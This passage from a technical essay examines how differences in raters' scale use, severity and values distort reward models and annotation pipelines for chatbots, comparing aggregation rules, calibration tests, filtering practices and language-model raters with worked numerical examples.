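If the forty really feel three times as strongly as the sixty, rescaling discards two thirds of their case. If they feel no more strongly and just spread their scores more widely, the raw total counts each of them three times. The developer doesn't need to know exactly which is true. Let one of the forty's points be worth k of the sixty's. B has the larger total if

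40 × 3 × k > 60

which means that k must be above one half. B should therefore win unless the forty stretch the scale more than twice as much as the sixty.

Two large groups are unlikely to differ that much by accident. In the calibration survey by Benjamin and colleagues, the stretch averaged about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29 between individuals. For the average of forty people chosen at random, the standard deviation would be 0.29/√40, or about 0.05. A twofold difference would require a shared habit, perhaps because the forty work for the same annotation company or come from a country where people favour the ends of a scale. A handful of anchors per person would probably reveal it, because errors in the individual estimates also average out. If the developer wants to give every rater an equal say, A wins whatever the anchors show.

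### What pairwise choices leave out

Many developers only ask raters which of two responses is better, which avoids the slider and the habits that come with it. They usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater is more likely to choose a response the better it is than the alternative. If rater j values the two responses at v_Aj and v_Bj, then

P(j chooses A) = σ(s_j (v_Aj − v_Bj)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

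Here s_j is how consistently the rater acts on a difference in valuation. A rater with a difference of 2 and a consistency of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, and so does a rater with a difference of 0.5 and a consistency of 4. The data depend only on the product of difference and consistency, so more comparisons of the same kind can't tell these raters apart. The stretch caused the same problem with scores. A rater who nearly always picks A may have a strong preference or may act very consistently on a slight one.

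Choices also don't show whether the rater finds either response acceptable.

#### What economists learned about scale

Economists met this problem when studying how people choose products and travel routes. They call s_j the scale, and some of them built models to separate random differences in scale from random differences in taste. Hess and Rose conclude in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the two can't be separated. If people differ only in scale, all their preferences grow or shrink together, so someone who seems to care twice as much about accuracy also seems to care twice as much about length. But we would see the same pattern if some people really did care more about everything. Hess and Rose argue that the models meant to separate scale from taste fit the data better than older ones only because they allow more flexible distributions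 of taste.

Hess and Train (2017) illustrate this in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* with people buying efficient appliances. Buyers who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, while those who hate borrowing may want rebates instead. Differences in scale also affect the correlation between the two preferences, so if it is 0.3, analysts can't tell from the data how much each influence contributed. Analysts who overlook this can draw wrong conclusions from their own normalization. Davis, Burton and Kragt show with two experiments in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* that the reported parameters vary with arbitrary decisions about normalization.

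Hess and Rose do not extend their objection to models that tie scale to a measured feature of the person or the choice, such as Swait and Louviere's 1993 model. But they warn that these models can attribute unexplained differences in taste to scale. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies a model of this kind to AI. It gives all raters the same reward function, multiplied by a "rationality" that depends on information about the rater. If doctors choose more decisively than students between two medical answers, the model will assign the doctors higher rationality, but they may instead care more about the errors in the worse answer.

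Summarizing each rater's consistency with a single number is also crude. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this number stays the same in every context. One number can't describe a programmer who compares code carefully but poems carelessly.

#### Adding response times

Recording how long raters take to choose may help where collecting more choices does not. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift diffusion model, a standard psychological account of decisions in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary and then chooses. Two raters may both choose A 88% of the time, but in this model the one with the stronger preference tends to decide sooner. With response times, the paper's method recovers the population's average preference as data accumulate, while a method that uses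 only choices keeps an error that more data do not remove. The evidence comes from synthetic data and an experiment in which people chose between rewards at different times. Raters of chatbots also have to read the responses, so a slow reader could be mistaken for someone with weak preferences.

*ResponseRank* (2025) makes a weaker assumption. It uses signals of preference strength only to rank each rater's own preferences. If Ruth's signal is stronger for one pair of responses than for another, the method treats her preference about the first pair as stronger, but it doesn't compare her signal with Omar's. This protects it from differences in how the two raters behave. It still fits one reward model to everyone, so it doesn't settle how much each person's preferences should count.

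### Disagreement that reward models miss

Before deciding how to weigh the sixty against the forty, a developer has to notice that the two groups disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) reports that standard reward models are bad at detecting such disagreement. The study examined two datasets that had kept each annotator's answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores.

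Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The HelpSteer2 figure depends partly on how annotators use the scale. A preference had to be at least two points to count as more than slight, and an annotator who uses only a narrow part of the scale rarely rates two responses that far apart.

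The researchers then judged why annotators had disagreed in samples from both datasets. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

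Some of the remaining disagreements concerned when and how a chatbot should refuse a request. These figures depend on the researchers' judgments, which agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Even so, most of the disagreements seem to reflect preferences, like Ines's dislike of disclaimers, more than carelessness.

#### Unanimous and divided verdicts look alike

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on these data and measured how strongly each model favoured one response over the other. The table gives the probability that the favoured response wins for the Bradley–Terry model, and the gap between the two predicted scores for the model trained on ratings.

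| Annotators' verdict | Bradley–Terry model, MultiPref | Model trained on ratings, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.81 points |
| Most called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.41 points |
| They disagreed | 0.80 | 0.71 points |
| They disagreed strongly | 0.82 | 0.83 points |

The models favoured one side as firmly when annotators disagreed strongly as when nobody opposed the majority, partly because the developer had combined each pair's annotations before training. A majority vote produces the same label whether annotators split three to one or four to none.

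Training on every annotator's answer should solve this by teaching the model a smaller difference for a 60 to 40 split than for a unanimous verdict. But the Bradley–Terry model trained this way became less confident about everything. Its probabilities for MultiPref were 0.67 when nobody opposed the majority and 0.66 when annotators disagreed.

#### Predicting a range of scores

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that predicts how likely annotators are to give each score from 1 to 5. They tested whether it could tell strongly disputed pairs from agreed ones, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. It scored 0.65, while the model that predicts only an average rating scored 0.49. It predicted which response annotators preferred about as accurately as the average-rating model (66% against 67%). At 0.65, the model is useful for choosing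 which pairs to inspect but not accurate enough to rely on for any single pair.

The range of predicted scores can also be misleading. If Ruth gives a response 5 and Omar gives it 2 only because they habitually use the scale differently, the response looks divisive even though they agree about it. This model identifies disputes by the predicted chance of 1s and 5s, so raters who favour the ends of the scale would make ordinary responses look contentious. Using anchors to remove differences in scale use before training would reduce this problem. Centring would too, but it would also hide disputes between people who like chatbots in general and people who don't.

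Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, instead train the reward model to reflect how much judgments agree. For each pair of responses, they ask a language model for ten simulated judgments and compute a margin that ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. The reward model is then trained to score the two responses further apart when the margin is larger. On test prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's estimates of how a population would divide rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

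Padmakumar and colleagues describe the margin as the group's strength of preference, but it only counts heads. In the 60 to 40 example it would be

|60 − 50| / 50 = 0.2

and it would stay at 0.2 if the forty felt a hundred times as strongly. They acknowledge that their method does not settle how to represent minorities fairly.

### How pooled choices weigh strong feelings

Pairwise choices do carry some information about strength, because people with strong preferences choose more consistently. Suppose the points in the example are true valuations and everyone has the same consistency, s. The logistic formula gives

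| Consistency | The sixty choose A | The forty choose A | All choices for A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 73% | 5% | 46% | B |
| s = 2 | 88% | 0.2% | 53% | A |

Each rater's valuations are the same in both rows. When choices are erratic, the sixty often choose against their mild preference, which lets the forty win. Once the sixty choose A more than five times in six, A has a majority even if the forty never choose it, so stronger feelings among the forty can't change the outcome.

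Aouad and colleagues describe this effect for models that learn from many different pairs. If differences between responses follow a normal distribution, standard training multiplies each person's preferences by the average variance of that person's choices. Someone who chooses a response with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and about 0.01 at 99%. People with strong preferences therefore have less influence than they would if the model averaged valuations. Aouad and colleagues also state that this influence vanishes as preferences become extremely strong, but under their assumed normal distribution, it levels off at a constant.

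#### Counting choices as Borda votes

Pooled comparisons have another property, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proved and Aouad and colleagues report: standard reward learning ranks responses as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, a response gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another response. To see the connection, suppose raters compare every pair equally often. When a Bradley–Terry model fits the data as well as possible, each response i satisfies

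sum over h of σ(r_i − r_h) = sum over h of the share of choices that i wins against h

where r_i is the reward of response i. The left side rises with r_i, so the response that wins the largest total share gets the highest reward.

Now add a third response, C, to the example. The sixty rank the responses A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A. If everyone always chooses the response they rank higher, the points are

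- A: 60 × 2 + 40 × 0 = 120
- B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- C: 60 × 0 + 40 × 1 = 40

B now gets the highest reward, although sixty of the hundred people still prefer A to B. C helped B because the forty ranked C between B and A. If the sixty had ranked the responses A, C, B and the forty B, A, C, then A would have won by 160 points to 80.

A Borda count uses the number of responses ranked between two others to measure how far apart those two are. That may be a reasonable guess when the responses are a fair sample of what a chatbot might write. But if a developer generates ten slight variations of C, the variations will inflate the distance between B and A for the forty who rank C between them, even though no one used a slider.

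### Rules for one shared chatbot

Developers who know that raters differ can train a single chatbot for all of them in several ways. These methods require different comparisons between people, and each method is only as reliable as the developer's evidence for the comparison it requires.

#### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues designed the Sign Estimator to recover the average preference from choices without tracking who made them. Standard training fits the model's predicted probabilities to the observed choices, whereas the Sign Estimator only counts how often the model prefers the response the rater chose.

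The Sign Estimator gives the right order if preferences are symmetric around the average, meaning that people who like A more than average, relative to B, are balanced by people who like it less by the same amounts. More than half of all choices then go to the response with the higher average valuation. The 60 to 40 example is not symmetric. The average difference is 0.6 points in B's favour, and the sixty are 1.6 points to one side of it while the forty are 2.4 points to the other. The Sign Estimator would rank higher whichever response received most of the choices, which was B at s = 1 and A at s = 2.

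To test the method, Aouad and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play 200 people, based on summaries of real people's survey answers, and estimate how likely each was to prefer one chatbot response to another. Across 43,834 pairs, the Sign Estimator cut disagreement with the panel's average preference from 12% to 8%. The reward model represents preferences as a direction in space, and the angle between the estimated and true directions fell from 63° to 41°. These results are encouraging because the simulated preferences were not symmetric.

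But the "true" preferences in this test were inferred from the simulated choice probabilities by assuming that everyone is equally consistent, so a persona with more extreme probabilities counted as feeling more strongly. Like Edgeworth's just-noticeable differences, this method uses people's inconsistency as a common unit of feeling. The simulation shows that the Sign Estimator recovers the average when that unit is right, but it can't show that the unit is right for people.

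#### From the average to the worst-off

Park and colleagues propose estimating a reward for each person and then combining the rewards with one of a family of rules. If N people give a response the rewards r₁ to r_N, its combined reward is

(1/α) × ln[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N]

As α approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. The more negative α is, the more the result depends on the people with the lowest rewards, until only the lowest counts.

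In the example, suppose each person's less preferred response is worth 0. With α = 0, B wins by 1.2 to 0.6. With α = −2, A wins by 0.37 to 0.25, because A leaves forty people at 0 while B leaves sixty there. If the forty give both responses one point less, the average still favours B by 0.6 points, but with α = −2 B now wins by 0.25 to −0.56. As with the worst-off rule, the developer therefore needs to know whether a severe rater is really dissatisfied.

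Adding the same amount to everyone's rewards doesn't change the outcome under these rules, but doubling or halving everyone's rewards can. In the original example with α = −2, halving all the rewards makes A and B score almost the same. Switching from a ten-point to a five-point scale could therefore affect the choice, unless the developer adjusts α to match.

*MaxMin-RLHF*, a method Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts raters into groups, fits a reward model to each, and trains the chatbot for the group that is worst off. Rewards learned from choices have no natural zero, so adding any constant to one group's rewards doesn't change how well its model fits. Someone therefore has to choose a zero for each group before the groups can be compared to find which is worst off.

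Park and colleagues also mention Nash bargaining, which measures how far each person's reward is above their own lowest reward and maximizes the product of these gains. Doubling one person's rewards, or adding a point to all of them, doesn't change the result. In the next table, the chatbot can write like A in some answers and like B in others, and everyone's less preferred response is again set to 0.

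| Rule | What it compares between people | Answers like A if the forty gain 3 points from B | Answers like A if they gain only 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | How much each person gains | None | All |
| Average after rescaling to the same range | Nothing | All | All |
| Worst-off group | How satisfied each group is | 75% | 50% |
| Nash bargaining | Nothing | 60% | 60% |

The worst-off rule gives the forty fewer of the answers they want if they feel strongly. When A's share is 75%, the sixty gain 0.75 points on average, and so do the forty, who gain three points a quarter of the time. Raters who spread their scores widely out of habit would thus lose influence under this rule, whereas they gain it under the average. The rule also ignores group size, so one person with unusual tastes could count as much as the other 99. Nash bargaining divides the answers in proportion to the number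 of people in each group, which resembles an equal say but still gives the minority some of the answers it wants.

Rules that protect the least satisfied rater also give raters a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Park and colleagues, all labelers but one put the chance that A is the better answer at 20%, and the last puts it at 60%. A rule that scores each answer by the lowest probability any labeler gives it produces a combined probability of one third for A. If the last labeler reports 87% instead, the combined probability rises to about 60%, matching that labeler's true opinion. Park and colleagues propose charging labelers for the effect of their reports on others. Labelers would then do best by reporting honestly, but such charges would be awkward to introduce in paid annotation work.

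### Separate reward models

If each person can have their own chatbot, the developer doesn't have to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Omar's severity becomes harmless, because it doesn't affect which response he likes best. The main difficulty is that few people supply enough ratings to train a model.

Park and colleagues therefore use the same model of responses for everyone and estimate only a short list of weights for each person. One rater might have a high weight on detail and another a negative weight on jokes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) aims to infer a new person's reward function from a small number of their choices. *PEBS*, from the first section, uses ratings rather than choices and gives each rater only a slope and an offset. It can describe Omar well, but Ines needs a model that accounts for disclaimers.

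A compromise is to train one model for each group of similar raters. More groups fit people's tastes better but leave less data for each model. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, two groups improved on a single standard model, but the results got worse with three or five.

The grouping can itself go wrong if it uses raw scores. In the report's first table, Omar gave 6, 5, 4 and 5, Ruth gave 9, 8, 7 and 8, and Ines gave 9, 2, 7 and 2. The sum of the squared differences between Omar's scores and Ruth's is

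3² + 3² + 3² + 3² = 36

and between Omar's and Ines's it is also 36. An algorithm that compares raw scores would have no reason to put Omar with Ruth, although they rank the responses alike. After centring, his distance from Ruth is 0 and his distance from Ines is still 36. Centring is useful here even if Omar's low opinion of chatbots is genuine, as long as the developer keeps the original scores for questions about satisfaction.

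*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also keeps groups separate while training the reward model. Its test uses 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, split equally into groups that prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. Each rater follows their group's preference 80 to 85% of the time. Such data are good for checking that a method can find groups that exist, but they don't show whether real raters form groups this distinct, or what happens if one group chooses far more consistently than another.

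### Keeping severity as an input

A developer can also leave the differences between raters in the data and give the reward model information about who is rating. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) describe this approach for the hate speech data in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*. They estimate each annotator's severity with a Rasch model, then give the prediction model that estimate along with the comment. The model can then predict how a lenient, average or severe annotator would label the same comment.

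In the earlier Rasch model example, correcting for severity would leave only the average rater's expected score, 2.98. A model that takes severity as an input can also predict the mild rater's 3.40 and the severe rater's 2.50, so the developer can check whether a response that satisfies the average rater would also satisfy a severe one.

The severity estimate doesn't show why a rater is severe or what the rater's particular tastes are. If it only moves all predicted scores up or down by the same amount, it helps the developer decide whether a response is acceptable but not choose between responses.

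#### Two views of racism

Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, use more than one number to describe each rater. Ten annotators each labeled the same 3,000 social media comments about immigration as racist or not. One called 379 comments racist and another called 1,575. All ten agreed on the label "racist" for only 5.2% of the comments and on "not racist" for 23.8%.

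In their model, annotator j calls comment i racist with probability

Φ(λ_j θ_i − γ_j)

where Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The comment's position on a scale of racism is θ_i, and λ_j is how closely the annotator's labels follow that scale. The threshold γ_j is higher for annotators who need more convincing. The model assigns each annotator to a cluster, and each cluster has its own θ for every comment. The number of clusters is not fixed in advance.

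Cucco and colleagues found two clusters of annotators, one with six members and one with four. The clusters' scales had a correlation of 0.60, so they agreed about most comments. The comments they disagreed about used more political language, often mixing opinions about the news with ambiguous hostility.

Thresholds varied widely within both clusters, from −0.09 to 2.03 in the larger and from −0.12 to 1.68 in the smaller. The annotator who called only 379 comments racist was in the same cluster as some who used the label freely. The clusters therefore reflect which comments people found racist more than how many, and correcting for severity alone would have missed the difference between the clusters. The thresholds are still ambiguous, because an annotator with a high threshold may be reluctant to use the word "racist" or may think fewer comments deserve it.

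A developer could give a reward model each rater's cluster and threshold to predict how each kind of rater would score a response. To train one chatbot, they would still have to choose one kind of rater or decide how much weight to give each. Weighting the clusters by size would give the larger one 60% of the influence, but that share depends on who was hired. The ten annotators had similar backgrounds, and a different panel might have split differently.

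## Checking whether calibration has imposed one group's standard

The people a developer happens to hire also determine who counts as severe. Suppose a panel has 80 older raters, who give chatbot responses an average of 3.4 out of 5, and 20 younger raters, who average 2.6. The panel's average is

0.8 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 2.6 = 3.24

If the developer centres each rater's scores and adds the panel's average back, both groups average 3.24. The older raters' average falls by 0.16 and the younger raters' average rises by 0.64. The younger raters' average moves four times as far because there are fewer of them, although the developer never decided that older people are better judges of a response. With 20 older raters and 80 younger ones, both groups would average 2.76.

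### How a standard gets in unnoticed

The developer can undo centring because the original scores still exist. Some other common practices favour one group's standard before anyone computes an average, and those are harder to undo.

#### Test questions with fixed answers

Developers often mix in questions with known answers to catch inattentive raters. This does no harm if people with different tastes can all pass. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes such tests for Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. Annotators were instructed to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. In each test, only one response was relevant to the request. For example, when a user wanted an essay for a school science project, the other responses were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Annotators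 could therefore pass regardless of what kind of essay they preferred.

Other tests assume the right answers to the question that people are rating. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), native speakers of several languages judged whether content was inappropriate in its values. Of every 50 samples, the researchers chose 10 that they expected annotators to call inappropriate. They considered the work in a language satisfactory if its speakers called those samples inappropriate more than 95% of the time. If speakers of one language found some of them acceptable, the researchers would be treating a difference in values as poor work.

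*MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labeled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, tested annotators on about 400 texts with answers that two language experts had reviewed. It told annotators about their mistakes and discarded all the work of anyone whose trust score fell below 70%. An annotator who sees anger where the experts see sadness can learn to answer "sadness" or risk having all their work discarded.

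A test can also select people for the way they use a scale. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) reports that the creators of one dataset included two control items and kept data only from raters who gave the true one +2 or +3 and the false one −2 or −3. This rule would have excluded a rater who was sure that the true item was true but answered +1 to avoid the ends of the scale.

Choosing test questions on which earlier raters agreed is safer, but it doesn't fully avoid the problem. For one set of texts, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used questions that 13 or 14 of 15 earlier annotators had answered the same way. The one or two who had disagreed would have failed the resulting test.

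*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) points out that annotators can easily recognize an unrelated attention check, pass it, and still do the real work badly, which is a reason to make tests resemble the real task. A developer who wants opinions could instead build a test by cutting a good answer off halfway, so that the right choice doesn't depend on taste.

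#### Training that rewards agreement

In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), 15 professional annotators compared pairs of AI responses. They first had a two-hour training session and practised on 100 examples with feedback, then attended regular calibration sessions while they worked. The paper treats higher agreement between annotators as a sign of better data, but agreement would also rise if the sessions had taught everyone to share the trainer's taste.

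Training may also affect how strongly people express a preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons collected through two companies. Annotators from one company usually said that a response was "better" or "much better", while the other company's annotators, who worked on languages other than English, more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual questions were easier because they came from an older collection of chats. But annotators gave strong judgments on programming questions from the same collection, so the age of the questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

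Raters also have financial reasons to go along with what they think the client wants. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and found that workers in insecure jobs often comply rather than give their honest opinion, to avoid losing pay. If Omar has learned to give a 7 when he thinks a 4 is right, the data contain only the 7, so no later analysis can recover the 4.

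#### Removing people who disagree

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2* how they cleaned a dataset that researchers later used to study divided opinions. At least three of about 1,000 American annotators scored each response from 0 to 4. If their scores for helpfulness differed by more than two points, two more annotators scored it, and only the three scores closest to one another stayed in the data. The company that managed the annotators also removed work by people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, Wang and colleagues dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining scores still differed by more than two points.

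Suppose three annotators give a response 4, 4 and 1, and two extra annotators give it 4 and 1. The average of all five scores is 2.8. Keeping only the three closest scores leaves three 4s, so the response enters the dataset with a perfect score and perfect agreement, although two of the five annotators thought it was poor.

In all, the researchers excluded about half of the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a weighted kappa of 0.47 to 0.71 during collection, and to 0.79 after the last step. Some of the first increase may reflect real improvement, since the researchers had also clarified their guidelines. But discarding scores that disagree raises agreement even if nobody's judgment improves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some differences may have come from individual preferences rather than misunderstandings.

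*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such filters remove the right people. It used two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers, meaning people who answer without doing the task properly. One contained safety ratings by 123 people, including 19 spammers, and the other was a survey of 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers. Three standard methods often removed people with unusual opinions and left spammers in. On the survey, no method at any setting classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer.

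The methods failed partly because they expect spammers to answer at random. Most real spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. If most people answer "no" to most questions, someone who always clicks "no" will agree with the majority more often than a careful dissenter. Fleisig and colleagues found that filtering did the least harm when it removed fewer than 5% of raters. Beyond that, the average scores moved further from those of the genuine raters.

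Filters can also exclude raters directly for being unusually lenient or severe. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) discarded the judgments of annotators who answered "yes" unusually often. This excludes people who click "yes" every time, but also people who like most arguments.

A filter that compares raters with their own earlier scores doesn't require them to agree with anyone else. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of personal tastes in images, removed 16 of 145 annotators for scoring the same image very differently on two occasions or giving every image nearly the same score. The second rule could still exclude someone who honestly finds most images equally unappealing.

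### The same raters under two standards

A developer who notices these problems may compare raters openly with a chosen reference standard. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the result depends on that choice.

They used ratings of AI-generated images that Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected for *Whose View of Safety?*. In that study, 637 people in the United States and Britain scored how harmful images were, from 0 to 4. Each of the 1,000 images was shown with the prompt that produced it. The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. For each image, five expert raters had also judged whether it was safe under written guidelines.

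#### A separate perception for each rater

In the model that Mishra and colleagues use, each image has an underlying harmfulness V_i, and rater j perceives it as

V_ij = f_j(V_i)

The function f_j can differ for every rater. The more harmful an image seems to a rater, the more likely the rater is to give it a high score. This model gives each rater a separate scale and treats none as the correct one, whereas the Rasch model puts everyone on one scale. But this model still assumes that all raters are responding to the same underlying quality.

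Nobody can observe V_i, so Mishra and colleagues use two measures to compare each group's scores with a reference that divides images into safe and unsafe.

One measure of broad distinctions is the probability that the rater gives a higher score to an image labeled unsafe in the reference than to one labeled safe. A tie counts as a failure.

The other concerns fine gradations. If a rater follows the reference closely, images scored 2 should be unsafe more often than images scored 1, and so on up the scale. Take two imaginary raters:

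| Score given | Share unsafe, Maya | Share unsafe, Leo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 2 | 40% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 45% |
| 4 | 90% | 85% |

Each step up Maya's scale is informative, but Leo's 1, 2 and 3 all mean the same thing when compared with the reference. On this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, Maya scores 0.72 and Leo 0.50.

#### Different groups come last

Measured against the experts' judgments, the Latinx and East Asian groups followed fine gradations least closely but did about as well as other groups on broad distinctions. Mishra and colleagues then replaced the experts with the rest of the crowd, leaving out whichever group they were evaluating. Against this reference, the Black groups came last on both fine gradations and broad distinctions.

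Both comparisons used the same raters and the same scores, but a developer who used these measures to drop the least responsive groups would drop Latinx and East Asian raters under one standard and Black raters under the other. Mishra and colleagues say they did not design the measures for excluding groups.

The ranking of groups also depends on the type of content. Against the expert reference, Latinx raters scored 0.34 on fine gradations for sexual images, while the other ethnic groups scored between 0.41 and 0.45. For violent images, Latinx raters ranked second of the five ethnic groups, and for images involving bias they were among the most responsive. A single correction for all Latinx raters would be wrong for at least some of these content types.

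The crowd is not a neutral reference either, because a group that sees harm differently from everyone else will score low however carefully its members work. Some evidence suggests this happened to Black raters. Their agreement was 0.26 with one another and 0.23 with other raters, a small but statistically significant difference. Carelessness would have lowered both figures. Latinx and East Asian raters agreed with raters outside their group about as much as with one another.

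#### What the comparison cannot explain

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may not perceive some harms the way historically marginalized groups do, while the experts' guidelines may cover those harms better. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Rastogi and colleagues did not collect the experts' demographic details, so they cannot separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of who the experts were.

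Raters can also score low on the measures because of how they habitually use the scale. A rater who gives every unsafe image a 4 and every safe image a 0 separates them perfectly but gets only 0.17 on fine gradations, because that measure depends on using the steps in between. In simulations by Mishra and colleagues, raters who moved many of their scores down did noticeably worse on broad distinctions. The researchers state that no purely numerical method can explain why groups differ, and they recommend asking people about their reasons.

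They also suggest choosing the most responsive raters from every group, to improve data for training a model on written guidelines. That makes sense if the aim is to apply the guidelines, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know what each group thinks. The panel would keep its mix of ages and ethnicities but contain only the members of each group who agree most with the reference.

### Who sets the scale when models do the rating

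Developers increasingly use language models to score text, which makes the choice of standard easier to overlook. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine language models the same ten questions that people had answered about the hate speech comments discussed in earlier sections. Each model rated up to 5,990 comments. The researchers then built a scale of hatefulness from the models' answers alone and compared it with the scale built from people's answers.

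The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. A rank correlation compares only order, so this doesn't prove that the models can replace people, though many developers would take it as proof. The correlation would be just as high if the models gave the gravest answers only on much stronger evidence, and to some extent they did. The questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide lay further up the models' scale, relative to the others, than on the human scale. The overall question of whether a comment was hate speech lay lower, so the models answered "yes" to it more readily.

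A platform that removes comments rated as hate speech and reports those rated as threats of violence could therefore remove more and report fewer after replacing its human raters with models, even though the comments would be ranked in almost the same order.

Sachdeva and Boudol also placed the models on the human scale. All nine models marked hate more readily than the median person. Correcting each model's overall severity would fix only part of this, because the differences depended on the target of the comment. Every model had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group, the model's severity differed from its usual level by a statistically significant amount.

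High agreement between models is also weak evidence that their scale works. The models agreed well on the question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), but its answer options did not work as successive steps. For some neighbouring options, the threshold for the stronger answer was lower than the threshold for the weaker one.

If nine models and three people rate each comment and the developer averages their scores, three quarters of the scores in the average come from models. Any correction toward the average will then move the people's ratings toward the models' ratings, and a filter based on agreement may remove the people's ratings first. Using people as the reference avoids this, but the developer still has to say which people. According to earlier research cited in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), both datasets and models disproportionately reflect the views of white, Western,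 college-educated annotators.

Munir and colleagues report that workers are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion from a model than to make the effort to disagree, so asking people to check a model's scores does not test those scores independently. People should instead score a sample of items before they see the model's scores.

### When one standard is the purpose

Imposing a standard is sometimes the goal. In prescriptive annotation, leaving raters' severity uncorrected would make the outcome depend on who rates an item, as it did for 17% of the candidates in the German exam, without respecting anyone's values.

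The same applies to chatbots. Suppose a company sends back any response that scores below 3 out of 5, and an average response gets 3.4 from an older rater and 2.6 from a younger one. The company will then accept one average response and send back another that is equally good, only because a different rater scored it.

I find this reply convincing where a rule exists and the people who wrote it can defend it. It doesn't justify using the panel's average as the rule, because the average changes with each round of hiring and nobody can look up what it requires.

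The company can also prevent unequal treatment by luck without adjusting anyone's scores. If it sends each response to one older rater and one younger rater, all responses are judged by the same mixture of standards. It still has to choose the mixture, but it does so openly and keeps the original scores.

### An audit with two groups

Now suppose the panel has 100 older and 100 younger raters, who all scored the same responses from 1 to 5. The two groups' averages are again 3.4 and 2.6. The developer also gave everyone calibration questions, on which the older raters' scores averaged 0.2 points higher than the younger raters'.

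| | Older raters | Younger raters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| After centring | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| After removing the gap on the anchors | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

The anchors support removing only 0.2 of the 0.8 points, so the other 0.6 may be a real difference of opinion.

#### How certain is the 0.6?

Suppose that raters' average scores for the responses have a standard deviation of 0.7 within each group, and their averages on the anchors one of 0.5. With 100 raters in each group, the standard errors of the two gaps are

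√(0.7²/100 + 0.7²/100) ≈ 0.10

√(0.5²/100 + 0.5²/100) ≈ 0.07

If the errors are independent, the remaining gap has a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.07²), or about 0.12. A 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.84, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With only ten raters in each group, the interval would run from about −0.15 to 1.35, and the developer could not rule out that the two groups have the same opinion.

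The errors are probably not independent, because a rater who scores the anchors low will often score the responses low too. The developer can allow for this by subtracting each rater's anchor average from that rater's response average and comparing the groups on the differences. This usually gives a narrower interval.

#### What if the anchors miss a habit?

The interval covers only random error. The anchors may also miss habits that raters have only when they score chatbots. Let m be the number of times larger the gap in scale use is on chatbot responses than on the anchors. The gap in opinion is then

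0.8 − 0.2m

| m | Gap due to scale use | Gap due to opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
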